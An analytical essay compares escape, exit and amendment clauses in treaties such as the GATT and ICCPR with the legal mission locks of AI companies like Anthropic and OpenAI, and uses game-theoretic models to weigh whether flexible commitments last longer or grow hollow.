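# Escape clauses in treaties as a model for the mission locks of AI companies

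## Escape clauses, exit rights and mission locks

Many treaties and company charters contain lawful ways to suspend, change or abandon the promises in them. Scholars of treaties have long asked whether such promises bind their makers more lastingly than rigid ones, or bind them less. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence, because the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have each set up legal arrangements to hold themselves to a public mission, and each has kept ways to alter those arrangements.

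A promise can suit its maker on the day of signing and become hard to keep a few years later, and everyone who might rely on it knows this. Suppose a government agrees to lower its tariffs. Imports then surge, a factory town loses its main employer, and an election is coming. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, treat such pressure as a shock that might come from a change in prices, a new technology that shrinks an industry, or a reform that shifts power between lobbies. When the government signs, neither it nor its trading partners can foresee how strong the demand for protection will be in later years. Companies face a similar problem. Founders who have little to sell may pledge to hold back an unsafe product, then find the pledge hard to keep once they have investors, customers and a rival about to release.

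A government that fears a bad year may refuse to make a rigid promise, or may make it and then break it when the bad year comes. If the promise is loose, partners who expect the government to escape it have less reason to keep their side. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares the lawful ways out of a treaty to insurance policies and argues that negotiators must calibrate how easy they are to use. He expects states to use an easy way out whenever the treaty is inconvenient, but if it is too onerous, they may never reach agreement, or may violate the treaty in large numbers once compliance becomes more burdensome.

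### The ways out of a treaty

These devices are collectively called flexibility provisions, and few treaties have none. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found an escape clause in 19 percent of a sample of international agreements and a withdrawal clause in 70 percent. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent of the sample, had neither clause and no time limit. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) gives the Outer Space Treaty as an example of a rigid treaty and contrasts it with the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members may alter their obligations in unusual circumstances.

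An escape clause lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation without breaking or leaving the agreement. The standard example is Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty on which the WTO rests. According to the WTO's official commentary, *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a country may suspend a tariff concession on a product if imports of it have risen because of both unforeseen developments and the concession itself, and if they cause or threaten serious injury to domestic producers. The suspension may go only as far and last only as long as the injury requires. The importing country must give written notice and offer to consult the exporting countries. If the two sides do not agree, the exporting countries may suspend concessions of equivalent value in return.

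An early dispute shows how much judgment this involves. Czechoslovakia complained after the United States withdrew a concession on women's fur felt hats. The working party that heard the case in 1950–51 agreed that a change in hat fashions was not in itself an unforeseen development, but accepted that nobody could have foreseen how much this one would affect competition. It thought the data on serious injury were inconclusive and gave the United States the benefit of the doubt.

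Human-rights treaties have their own escape clause, the derogation. Under Article 4 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a state may depart from some of its duties during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It may not derogate from certain rights, including the right to life and freedom from torture and slavery. It must immediately tell the other parties which provisions it has suspended and why, and tell them again when the suspension ends. The committee that monitors the covenant added in the United Nations' *General comment No. 29* (2001) that a derogating state must make the return to full respect for the covenant its main objective. A commentator in *IL/IR Symposium* (2013), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, fairly objected to calling this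 temporary relief an "escape", though the term has stuck.

A reservation is a statement a state makes when signing or joining a treaty that some provision will not apply to it, or will apply only in modified form. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets general rules for agreements between states, forbids reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose. Algeria made a reservation to Article 23(4) of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, which concerns the equality of spouses. The Netherlands objected that the reservation was incompatible with the covenant's object and purpose, but accepted that the covenant was in force between the two countries.

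An exit clause lets a party leave a treaty lawfully, usually after notice. A WTO member, for instance, may withdraw six months after giving notice. Helfer reports that six or twelve months is the most common notice period, that some treaties rule out withdrawal in their first years, and that most don't require reasons. The main exception is arms-control treaties, which usually require an explanation but let the departing state judge whether its reasons suffice. Where a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention's default rule allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then only on twelve months' notice. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no exit clause, though North Korea tried to leave it. Exits are uncommon but not extremely rare. Helfer counted 1,546 exits among 5,416 multilateral agreements registered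 since 1945, all of them from just 191 agreements.

The amendment route is the procedure for changing a rule permanently, including whose consent it needs. Under Article 29 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), any party may propose an amendment, and the Secretary-General must call a conference if a third of the parties favour one. An amendment that passes at the conference then needs approval by the General Assembly and acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and it binds only those that accept it. Practice varies a good deal. Bélanger and Morin's *Treaty amendment procedures* surveyed 491 such procedures in environmental agreements alone.

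A treaty may also have an expiry date. The New START treaty of 2010, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a term of ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. After that, parties that want to continue must negotiate again.

### Suspending a rule, changing it and leaving it

Invoking an escape clause suspends a duty without changing the rule, so the duty applies again after the emergency without renegotiation. An amendment replaces the rule, and restoring the old one takes a second amendment. An exit ends the rule for the party that leaves. Under the Vienna Convention, that party no longer has to perform the treaty, but rights and obligations already created under it survive. A state that wants to return has to join again, as the United States did after leaving the International Labour Organization in the 1970s.

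A state's conduct can blur these distinctions. A state that renews the same emergency year after year has in effect amended the treaty for itself, which worries human-rights lawyers. Exit can also have the effect of amendment, as it did when the United States and the European Communities rewrote the rules of world trade in the mid-1990s. Helfer recounts that they withdrew from the old GATT and ratified the new WTO agreements as a single package, which left developing countries to accept a broad set of obligations they had not chosen.

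The distinction matters for companies because the best-known argument for escape clauses depends on the rule coming back into force. In Rosendorff and Milner's formal model, a country that uses the clause incurs a penalty and returns to cooperation in the next period. A company that rewrites a rule once it becomes burdensome has amended the rule, and an argument about temporary relief does not automatically cover amendments.

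### Participation, depth and compliance

People who ask whether a treaty works may be asking about participation, depth or compliance. Participation is how many parties, and which ones, take on the commitment. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) defines depth as how far an agreement requires its members to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom acknowledge that depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe this alternative, and they suggest using the situation at signing, or the trend before it, as a rough substitute. Compliance means keeping to the rules, which includes using an escape clause lawfully.

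We can learn little from high compliance alone. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But she hasn't checked what they were playing, and the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and may comply because they chose easy ones.

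A treaty can therefore do well on one measure and badly on another. If a hundred countries promise to keep tariffs below 50 percent when none of them would have charged more than 45, participation is wide and compliance is perfect, but depth is zero. A treaty in which ten countries promise to cut tariffs from 45 percent to 20, and one of them breaks the rule twice, has lower participation and compliance but changes far more. An escape clause raises the compliance rate even if every government does exactly what it would have done anyway, because some conduct that would have been a violation now counts as lawful suspension.

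The evidence on whether deeper treaty commitments reduce participation is mixed. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and the WTO, notes that the few tests comparing different regimes find little support for such an effect. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2017), in *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, found that more specific obligations reduce participation but monitoring and enforcement do not.

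### What a mission lock is made of

A mission lock is a legal or organisational arrangement meant to keep a company to a stated public purpose when that purpose conflicts with profit. Many locks rely on mission guardians, people whom investors did not choose and who may override them for the sake of the mission. Mission locks are built mostly from ordinary parts of American company and trust law.

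The first of them is the public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a public benefit alongside profit. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were outside counsel to Anthropic and helped draft the arrangement they describe, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this form allows directors to pursue the stated benefit and the interests of the people the company affects, as well as stockholders' financial interests. The legal duty is real but loose, because directors have wide discretion in balancing these aims. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only stockholders with a minimum holding, and not members of the public, can sue over it.

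A company can protect its mission with a special class of shares that carries the right to elect directors but almost no claim on profits. At Anthropic, the trustees of a purpose trust hold these shares and are eventually to elect a majority of the board. Trustees normally act for beneficiaries, who can take them to court. A purpose trust serves a purpose instead of beneficiaries, so someone else must have the right to enforce it. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trust agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. This seems awkward, because the trustees are there to check those same parties' pursuit of profit.

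OpenAI relies on a different device with a similar function, a controlling nonprofit. The nonprofit holds the votes that choose the company's directors, and its own board must serve its charitable purpose. State attorneys general supervise charities, so under this structure a public official has standing to go to court when the board neglects that duty.

Supermajority rules determine how hard it is to undo the other parts of a mission lock. A charter may require far more than half of the votes for certain changes, which protects the lock against a bare majority of investors. The same rule can also serve as an override, letting stockholders change or remove the lock without the guardians' consent. Anthropic's arrangement contains such an override, which its lawyers call a kind of failsafe. In treaty terms, it is an amendment procedure. The lawyers' account describes no way to suspend the trustees'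 powers temporarily.

All of these parts are legally enforceable, though a court will enforce the charter as it stands today, not as it stood when the company announced it. A safety policy is a company's published set of rules on when it will train or release AI models and with what safeguards. By itself, it is only an announcement, by contrast with the charter, and the company can rewrite it without amending the charter. Legislators can attach legal consequences to such a policy. A 2025 California statute on advanced AI provides for civil penalties when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework, but the developer may still revise the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

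### Three positions

Opinions differ on how a lawful way out affects a commitment. One view, drawing on Rosendorff and Milner, is that it sustains a real commitment if relief is temporary and carries a penalty, because the party that uses it accepts the penalty, returns to compliance and leaves the rule intact. Another, in the spirit of Downs and colleagues, is that an easy way out empties the commitment, because the parties end up keeping only promises that require little of them. Sceptics of the comparison argue that treaties cannot settle the question for companies, because states that sign a treaty can watch one another and retaliate, while a company makes its promise to a public that is not a party to its charter and has no concessions to withdraw.

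## The case that an escape clause makes a commitment last

A rigid promise lasts until its maker has more to lose by keeping it than by breaking it. Using a mathematical model of two trading governments, Rosendorff and Milner argue that an escape clause can let an agreement survive such periods, provided that using the clause carries a penalty.

### A promise with no way out

Each year in the model, both governments decide how much to protect their own industry with tariffs. Each government wants low prices for consumers, tariff revenue and profits for its domestic firm, and the weight it gives to those profits changes at random from year to year, which is the political shock. Each government knows how strong this year's pressure is at home but not abroad.

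The two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Each gets a payoff P if both keep tariffs low and a smaller payoff N if both protect. If only one protects, it gets D, the highest payoff, and its partner gets S, the lowest. The temptation to cheat, B, is D minus P. A shock that strengthens the industry's lobby raises B.

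Because the game repeats every year, a threat can keep both sides honest. Suppose each government keeps its tariffs low until somebody cheats, and then both protect forever. Cheating brings a gain of B once and a loss of P − N in every later year. Governments care less about later years, and the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff next year is worth today. All future years together are worth δ/(1 − δ) times a single year. A government therefore keeps its word as long as B is no larger than δ/(1 − δ) times P − N. For the agreement to be safe this must hold even in the worst year, which gives the condition

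δ ≥ max B / (P − N + max B)

Here max B is the largest possible temptation, and P − N is how much more a year of cooperation is worth than a year of mutual protection. More valuable cooperation lowers the patience the agreement needs. A larger worst-case temptation raises it, and as max B grows the fraction approaches 1, so only governments that value next year almost as much as this one can keep the promise. Because the condition depends on how bad the worst year is and not on how often it comes, a severe shock once in fifty years rules out a permanent rigid agreement just as surely as one every other year.

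### A worked example

Let P be 3, N be 1 and S be 0. Each country has a 10% chance of a bad year, independent of the other country and of earlier years. The temptation B is 10 in a bad year and 1 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.75, so all future years together are worth three times the current one.

Without an escape clause, a government that cheats loses 2 in every later year, and those losses are worth 6 today. That is enough to deter it in an ordinary year, when cheating gains 1, but not in a bad year, when cheating gains 10. The formula gives the same answer, since deterring cheating in a bad year requires a discount factor of at least 10/12, or 0.83, and the governments' is only 0.75. The governments can still cooperate until either country has a bad year, but then the agreement collapses for good. The chance that neither country has a bad year in a given year is 0.81, so the chance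 that the agreement survives ten years is about 12 percent.

With an escape clause, a government may protect its industry for one year if it pays a cost k, and it returns to low tariffs the year after. Its partner does not retaliate, because the partner may want to use the clause one day too. In an ordinary year, a government gains 1 from escaping, before paying k, so it keeps its tariffs low if k is more than 1. In a bad year, it gains about 9 on average, allowing for the chance that the partner escapes too, so it prefers escaping to complying if k is less than about 9.

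The government could also cheat in a bad year, which avoids the cost k but ends cooperation. The critical cost K is the value of k at which paying and cheating are equally attractive, and it depends on what an average year under the agreement is worth. With probability 0.81 neither country has a bad year and each government gets 3. With probability 0.09 only the partner has one, and the government gets 0. With probability 0.09 only the government has one, and it gets 13 − k. With probability 0.01 both have one and escape, and each gets 1 − k. An average year is therefore worth 3.61 − 0.1k to the government. After a breakdown it would get 1 each year, so cooperation is worth 2.61 − 0.1k more per year. Paying is at least as good as cheating when k ≤ 3 × (2.61 − 0.1k), which means k is at most about 6.02.

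| Cost of escape | In an ordinary year | In a bad year | Expected total payoff per government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Escapes | Escapes | 2.0 |
| 2 | Keeps tariffs low | Escapes, then returns | 13.6 |
| 5 | Keeps tariffs low | Escapes, then returns | 12.4 |
| 7, or no clause | Keeps tariffs low | Cheats, and cooperation ends | 10.6 |

The totals discount future years, and a government with no agreement would get 4. At a cost of 0.5, both governments would escape every year and bear that cost for tariffs they could charge freely without an agreement, so they would do better to end it.

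These numbers make the clause look better than it should, because a government that escapes in a bad year gains 10 while its partner loses only 3, so the pair comes out ahead. Rosendorff and Milner define cooperation as the tariffs that maximise the two governments' combined payoff, so the partner should lose more from an escape than the escaping government gains. But if S is −8, so that the partner loses 11, the clause still works for costs between about 1.8 and 4.4. At a cost of 2, each government expects a total of 10.8 with the clause and 8.8 without it.

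### What follows from the model

Without the bad years, the governments in the example would need a discount factor of only 0.33 and would have no use for an escape clause. Uncertainty about future pressure makes a clause worth having, so Rosendorff and Milner expect to find escape clauses where leaders cannot predict what voters and lobbies will demand. They point out that trade agreements and fixed exchange-rate systems usually have them, while arms-control treaties such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty do not. They suggest this is because the public and interest groups take less part in arms control. They also note that the main users of trade escape mechanisms, including the United States, Canada and Australia, are democracies, where an unexpected shock can make a leader lose an election.

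They offer these as facts that fit the theory and leave a proper test to others. But in the closing article of the project they wrote for, Koremenos and colleagues report that 24 percent of human-rights agreements in a random sample had escape clauses, compared with 5.4 percent of economic agreements. Although the economic figure covers more than trade, the gap suggests that exposure to economic shocks is at most part of the explanation.

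The cost of escape must also be neither too low nor too high, as the table shows, and Rosendorff and Milner find examples of both failures in the history of exchange rates. Under the postwar Bretton Woods system, a country could devalue in case of "fundamental disequilibrium", a term so vague that countries invoked it often and cooperated little. Europe's later Exchange Rate Mechanism grew steadily stricter about devaluation as its members moved towards a single currency, and Britain and Italy left it in 1992. Both cases fit the model, but currency crises have many causes, and two cases are too few to isolate the effect of the cost of escape.

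There is better evidence that penalties affect how often governments use an escape clause. Governments invoked the GATT escape clause, which entitled exporters to compensation or retaliation, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. From 1970 onwards they used the GATT's antidumping rules, which let them shut out imports with a smaller penalty, more than two thousand times. A heavy penalty for using one clause may therefore push governments towards an easier way out, so the designers of an agreement have to consider all the ways out together.

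Rosendorff and Milner go too far when they say that an escape clause can sustain cooperation at any discount factor because negotiators can always lower the penalty for using it to suit impatient governments. The penalty also has to stay high enough to deter escape in ordinary years. In the example it cannot fall below 1, and governments with a discount factor under about 0.28 would not accept even that to save the agreement. The clause still greatly widens the range of governments that can cooperate, lowering the minimum discount factor from 0.83 to about 0.28.

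Rosendorff and Milner also claim that escape clauses make agreements easier to conclude. The political scientist James Fearon had argued that the longer parties expect to live with an agreement's terms, the harder each bargains over them and the longer they take to agree. Rosendorff and Milner reply that a party with an escape clause is not permanently stuck with the original division of gains. They also argue that a party has less reason to fight over the terms because it doesn't know, when it signs, whether it will use the clause itself or have to tolerate a partner using it. Following the legal scholar Alan Sykes, they add that negotiators offer more concessions when they know they can withdraw one in an emergency. Other researchers have collected data on whether flexible treaties in fact attract more members.

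The argument resembles the theory of efficient breach in contract law, as Rosendorff and Milner acknowledge. That theory holds that the law should let a party break a contract and pay damages when performance would cost more than it is worth. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, though, the party that escapes bears the cost k and the partner receives no compensation. The partner bears the harm and can use the clause itself when its own turn comes.

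### Why anyone would pay

No court or police force can make a government pay the penalty, k, for using an escape clause. In the model, it pays because only payment distinguishes escape from cheating. A government that raises its tariff and visibly pays k can return to cooperation the next year with its reputation intact, but if it doesn't pay, its partner treats it as a cheat and cooperation ends. As long as k is below K, the government is better off paying than cheating, so the penalty needs no outside enforcement.

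The international institution therefore only has to check whether the escaping government has accepted the agreed penalty and tell the others. It need not punish anyone. Rosendorff and Milner compare this role to the law merchant, a system in which traders relied on a central record of one another's past conduct. Partners need this information to distinguish a genuine emergency from a broken promise. Without it, they must either punish both, which makes the agreement as fragile as one with no escape clause, or tolerate both, which makes it as weak as one that lets governments escape freely.

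Using an escape clause can burden a country in several ways. Under the GATT, a country could avoid retaliation by lowering a different trade barrier. It might also have to pay to prove injury, or commit the protected industry to a restructuring plan. The model assumes that states bear these burdens when they use the clause, but whether they do is a separate question.

The model also assumes that the two governments are identical and so agree at once on the best cost for using the escape clause. Real parties would differ. Rosendorff and Milner observe that a country that can absorb shocks easily would want a high cost, while one whose government gives in easily to special interests would want a low one. They leave that bargaining for later research.

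### When states should want flexibility

The model was part of a larger project on why international institutions differ so much in design. *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, sets out the project's premise that states deliberately choose an institution's features to solve particular problems. In the paper's terms, an escape clause provides adaptive flexibility, which deals with a special case and leaves the rules alone. The paper distinguishes this from transformative flexibility, which opens the rules themselves to renegotiation, for example through an expiry date that forces the members to negotiate again.

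They put forward three conjectures about flexibility. It should increase with uncertainty about the state of the world, because a country that can adjust later need not choose between a risky commitment and no agreement. It should also increase when the parties disagree sharply about how to share the gains, since a flexible deal doesn't fix the shares for good. And it should decrease as the number of members grows. Renegotiation among forty countries is slow and expensive, and each extra member might hold up the deal to get a better share, or read an escape clause more broadly than its drafters meant. They suggest that larger groups may prefer an escape clause combined with a central body that watches for abuse.

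The project then tested these conjectures in eight studies, on subjects from air fares to prisoners of war. According to the closing article by Koremenos and colleagues, all five studies that addressed uncertainty supported the conjecture about it. Three of the four that addressed disputes over shares supported the conjecture about those disputes, and the only study that addressed numbers supported the conjecture that flexibility declines as the number of parties grows. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the contributors concentrated on the conjectures most relevant to their cases, and one of the eight studies, Rosendorff and Milner's own article, is mainly a model.

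The closing article also reports an objection from two contributors, Mitchell and Keilbach, that the conjectures leave out some benefits of rigidity. Suppose a downstream country pays an upstream one to stop polluting a river. Each side's benefit depends on the other doing exactly what it promised, so both may prefer rules that leave no room for adjustment. Koremenos and colleagues wonder whether Rosendorff and Milner's result would hold in a large group, where many countries use the clause at once and the threat to punish cheats may not be credible.

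### When only the government knows how much pressure it faces

A government that wants to use an escape clause has reason to exaggerate its difficulties. In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Bagwell and Staiger (2005) ask what an escape clause can achieve when the government's partners can see lobbying and protests but cannot verify how strong the pressure is.

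In Bagwell and Staiger's model, as in the WTO, a negotiated tariff is a ceiling, and a government may charge less. An escape clause adds a higher ceiling for exceptional years. If a government can use the higher ceiling without giving anything up, it will claim that the year is exceptional whenever it wants to exceed the lower one, and charge whatever tariff it likes best up to the higher limit. The lower ceiling then has no effect. Bagwell and Staiger prove that such a clause can do no better than a single, well-chosen ceiling with no escape clause.

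Rosendorff and Milner had already seen that a fixed payment for escape discourages opportunistic use. In Bagwell and Staiger's account, the payment also serves as evidence. A government that accepts a real cost shows that its need is genuine, so nobody has to investigate whether it is telling the truth. Bagwell and Staiger work out three forms the cost could take.

A rule could require a government that uses the escape clause to charge exactly the higher tariff. A government under mild pressure would not want a tariff that high, so it would stay under the ordinary ceiling. The GATT has never had such a rule, which would also force some governments that do escape to set a tariff that hurts both themselves and their partners.

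Alternatively, the escaping government could pay its partner, and pay more for a higher tariff. The partner keeps this money, whereas the cost in Rosendorff and Milner's model is lost to both governments. If the governments are patient enough, a suitable scale of payments leads each to choose the tariff that is best for the two countries together every year. Bagwell and Staiger note that the rules of the GATT and the WTO had never required cash payments between governments, but they suggest that compensation and retaliation may serve the same purpose.

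A waiting period can also discourage overuse of an escape clause. If a government that escapes this year cannot escape next year, it has a reason to save the clause for a serious emergency. Under WTO rules, a country that uses the escape clause to protect an industry for some number of years must then go without such protection in that industry for the same number of years. Bagwell and Staiger show that a clause with a waiting period can work better than a single ceiling, though their proof requires that governments be patient and that mild and severe pressures be about equally likely.

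When the WTO introduced the waiting period, it also weakened the older penalty by barring exporting countries from retaliating in the first three years if the country using the escape clause met certain criteria. Rosendorff and Milner regard the change as evidence for their theory, since officials thought the clause had become too burdensome and wanted to draw countries back from worse forms of protection. Bagwell and Staiger are more cautious, because the change removed a check on false claims and left the waiting period to replace it. They leave open whether the WTO's stronger system for settling disputes can identify false claims directly.

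Beshkar and Bond (2017) later took up that possibility in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*. They assume that an investigation can establish how much pressure a government faces, but that investigating is costly. A government can set any tariff up to the ceiling but must go through the investigation to exceed it. They find that negotiators agree on lower ceilings when investigations cost less, because governments that can reliably exceed the ceiling in an emergency need less room beneath it in ordinary years. A government can therefore prove that it needs an exception instead of paying for one, if somebody outside the government is able to examine the facts.

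### If a company were in the governments' position

Suppose an AI company has pledged not to release any model before an outside group has tested it for dangerous abilities, and a rival is about to launch a competing product. If the company's situation resembles that of the governments in the model, a pledge with a costly, temporary way out should outlast a rigid one. The company might suspend the rule for ninety days, pay a large sum into a fund it doesn't control, and then be bound by the rule again. An auditor would tell the public whether the company had paid and whether it had resumed testing.

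The payment would have to exceed what the company could earn by skipping the tests in an ordinary quarter, or the company would suspend the rule routinely. It would also have to be less than the company would lose by dropping the pledge. The company would lose something only if someone whose cooperation it values, such as a rival that holds back on the same terms, would stop cooperating if it broke the rule without paying. If nobody would, the critical cost K is zero, and the company has no reason to pay anything.

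If Bagwell and Staiger are right about private information, the company should not be able to trigger the clause merely by declaring that competition has become dangerous, because its managers know far more than outsiders about how much a delay would hurt. It would have to pay, submit to an investigation, or give up the right to suspend the rule again for some time.

The argument also depends on the pressure being temporary. Rosendorff and Milner assume that a bad year makes the next one no more likely to be bad. If a company's rivals moved ahead and stayed there, the company would face the same temptation every quarter and would end up either paying a regular fee to ignore its rule or abandoning the rule. The argument also would not justify the investor override that the scholars Fried and Reiter defend, because an override lets investors remove a mission lock permanently rather than suspend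 it for a bad year.

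## The case that easy exit empties a commitment

Rosendorff and Milner explain how an escape clause can help a demanding agreement survive a bad year, but they take the demands as given. Critics of easy exits look first at how much governments promise. They suspect that governments that can leave easily will sign agreements that barely change what they do, and they don't count it as a success when such an agreement lasts for decades.

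### Promises that require little

By the mid-1990s several scholars, whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, had concluded that states generally keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two of its leading members, blamed most violations on vague wording, lack of means, or social and economic change, and recommended persuasion and technical help over sanctions. Downs and colleagues accept most of these findings but reject the advice, since states may keep their treaties because they choose to sign easy ones.

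Suppose twenty countries each agree to emit no more than 100,000 tonnes of a pollutant a year. Seventeen of them are already under the limit, with average emissions of 80,000 tonnes. Two emit 102,000 and one emits 130,000. Once the treaty is in force, the two cut their emissions to 100,000, while the largest polluter and the other seventeen change nothing. The compliance rate is 95 percent, but total emissions have fallen only from 1,694,000 tonnes to 1,690,000, or about a quarter of one percent.

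Downs and colleagues think many real agreements are like this. SALT II, an American-Soviet arms agreement of the 1970s, reduced the number of launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. They cite a 1994 analysis of the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In it, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded that polluters were already prepared to make the cuts the protocol required.

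They attribute this shallowness to weak enforcement. In their model, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 percent, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the agreed cut gets larger. A 5 percent cut holds if cheating is punished for two periods, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. States that are unwilling to punish one another must therefore settle for small cuts.

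This argument is about enforcement and applies only partly to exit clauses. Helfer (2005) points out in *Exiting Treaties* that a state that withdraws properly does not face the treaty's sanctions for ceasing to cooperate. The remaining members can still try to exclude it from the treaty's benefits, but some benefits are hard to withhold. A country that leaves a tariff agreement can expect higher tariffs abroad, which is roughly the punishment it would get for cheating, while one that leaves a pollution agreement still benefits from its neighbours' cleaner air. Easy exit should therefore damage pollution agreements more than tariff agreements.

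Downs and colleagues also doubt that the governments setting the penalties want the deepest possible cooperation. Political leaders gain from protecting an industry when its lobby will pay them well for it, but they don't know in advance when that will happen. They therefore choose penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when they would gain from it. Rosendorff and Milner call almost the same penalty optimal, but they mean optimal for governments that care about industry profits as well as consumers, and consumers might prefer a higher one.

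Defenders of flexibility can reply that a shallow agreement may deepen later. Downs and colleagues agree, and regard world trade and European integration as the best examples, but they note that enforcement grew stronger in both cases. Under the GATT, either party to a dispute could veto the ruling, and the members used sanctions only once. Under the WTO, only a unanimous vote can block a ruling. Yet the WTO kept its exit and escape clauses, so stronger enforcement seems to have mattered more than restricting exit.

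The arms agreements that ended the Cold War are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. START cut the strategic warheads it covered by 40 percent without strong enforcement provisions. They reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so its earlier arms programme is a poor guide to what would have happened without a treaty. That reply is reasonable, but it sets aside some of the strongest evidence against their view. A better test would follow shallow agreements over several decades to see whether they deepen while their exits remain open.

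### Members who join because they can leave

Helfer expects an exit clause to persuade more states to ratify a treaty, other things being equal. But an easy exit mostly benefits states that expect to break their promises, so the additional members are likely to include many that will use it.

If the twenty countries lower their limit to 70,000 tonnes but let any member suspend it by sending a letter, all twenty can sign without changing anything. The treaty then looks broader and stricter than one with five members who actually cut their emissions, but it reduces emissions less. As Helfer notes, it may also discourage members who meant to comply but fear that their partners will leave.

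The Mediterranean Plan, an agreement to protect the sea from pollution, shows how trying to include every state can weaken the rules. According to Downs and colleagues, its negotiators reached consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased. They suggest that a smaller group, limited to states that will rarely need to break the rules, might agree on stricter ones and enforce them, but they admit they don't know whether states have to choose between wide membership and deep commitments. The Mediterranean case doesn't settle this, because its rules were weak from the start and its problems didn't come from members leaving.

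An escape clause could keep out the members that critics worry about if states lose something each time they use it. Suppose membership is worth 5 to a state over ten years, apart from the burden of complying, and each use of the clause loses it 2. A state that expects one emergency would lose 2 and may well join. A state that expects to escape every other year would lose 10, so it does better to stay outside, where it can do as it likes without that loss. Helfer observes that a strict exit clause weeds out less serious states at the start, while a permissive one later gives struggling members an alternative to habitual violation. An escape clause might do some of both if the loss from using it is set at the right level.

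This reply fails if nobody enforces the penalty for using the clause, or if governments value the prestige of membership so highly that they will accept the penalty even for frequent escapes. Researchers could test it by comparing how far each state was from the standard when it joined with how often it later used the clause. If a few members attracted by the clause account for most of its use, the critics are right about which states join.

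### Threats to leave

A right to leave can change an agreement even if nobody leaves. Suppose five countries manage a fishery together, and the arrangement is worth 10 a year to each. The largest would still earn 9 on its own, but if it left, the arrangement would be worth only 4 to each of the others. Because it would lose only 1 by leaving while each of the others would lose 6, it can demand a bigger quota or a looser rule, and the others may be better off agreeing. All five have the same legal right to leave, but it is worth most to the country with the best alternative.

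Helfer borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's terms to describe states that use exit, or the threat of it, to increase their voice. The United States once gave notice that it was leaving the Warsaw Convention on air transport because it wanted different rules on airlines' liability. Once it got them, it withdrew the notice, which had not yet taken effect. When the United States did leave the International Labour Organization, and later UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, the loss of American funding put pressure on both to change. Helfer warns that treaty databases do not record threats, so counts of withdrawals understate how much the right to leave matters.

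The burden of using an escape clause is a weak answer here, because a state that only threatens to leave doesn't bear it. A loss attached to leaving would help more, since it makes the threat less believable. Schmidt, a political scientist, estimated such a loss using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations. He found that in the seven years after a withdrawal, the other members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the state that had left. Other states evidently do react to a lawful exit, though a powerful country might consider the loss acceptable.

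Defenders of exit clauses can also say that powerful states have this leverage anyway, because they can threaten to break a treaty that they cannot lawfully leave. Helfer thinks an open breach is likely to hurt a state more than a lawful exit, because it can bring sanctions. If so, an exit clause makes the threat less risky. The members may still benefit if the threat forces them to repair a treaty that no longer works, but Helfer's examples don't show how often this happens. Researchers would have to compare the negotiating records of similar treaties with and without easy exits, to see whether terms shift towards the members with the best alternatives more often when exit is easy.

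### What a signature tells other people

Observers can learn about a party's intentions from its promise only if parties with different intentions would have refused to make it. Suppose ten governments are considering a treaty, and five of them intend to keep it. If leaving has no consequences, all ten may sign, and an observer who trusts any one of them has only an even chance of being right. If the consequences of leaving deter four of the five insincere governments, six will sign, five of them sincere.

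The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, shows that membership can reveal little about a state's commitment. Helfer writes that Germany, Italy and Japan used their right to withdraw in the years before the Second World War and so avoided even the mild sanctions the League had tried to impose. But they might also have broken an irrevocable promise.

The best reply is that observers can also watch what a party does after it signs. A government that keeps a tariff low through a recession, when it could easily have left the agreement, reveals more about its intentions than one that had no way out. But good behaviour is informative in this way only once the promise has become hard to keep. Outsiders learn little from an AI company's compliance with a safety rule that has never delayed one of its products. Comparing members of easily abandoned agreements with similar parties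 outside them, in years when both were under pressure, would help show whether the promise changed members' conduct.

### Guardians who do too little

A company's commitment can also fade while every rule protecting it stays in place. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this amoral drift. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company at a high price because it plans to raise profits by polluting. Many shareholders would rather the company stayed clean, but they sell because each holds too few shares to affect the outcome and so doesn't feel responsible for it. Directors who see this coming may start polluting first, to keep the share price up and the bidder away. Some directors also believe the law obliges them to maximise profit. The remedies that Hart and Zingales consider, such as a board modelled on a charitable foundation's, take power away from shareholders.

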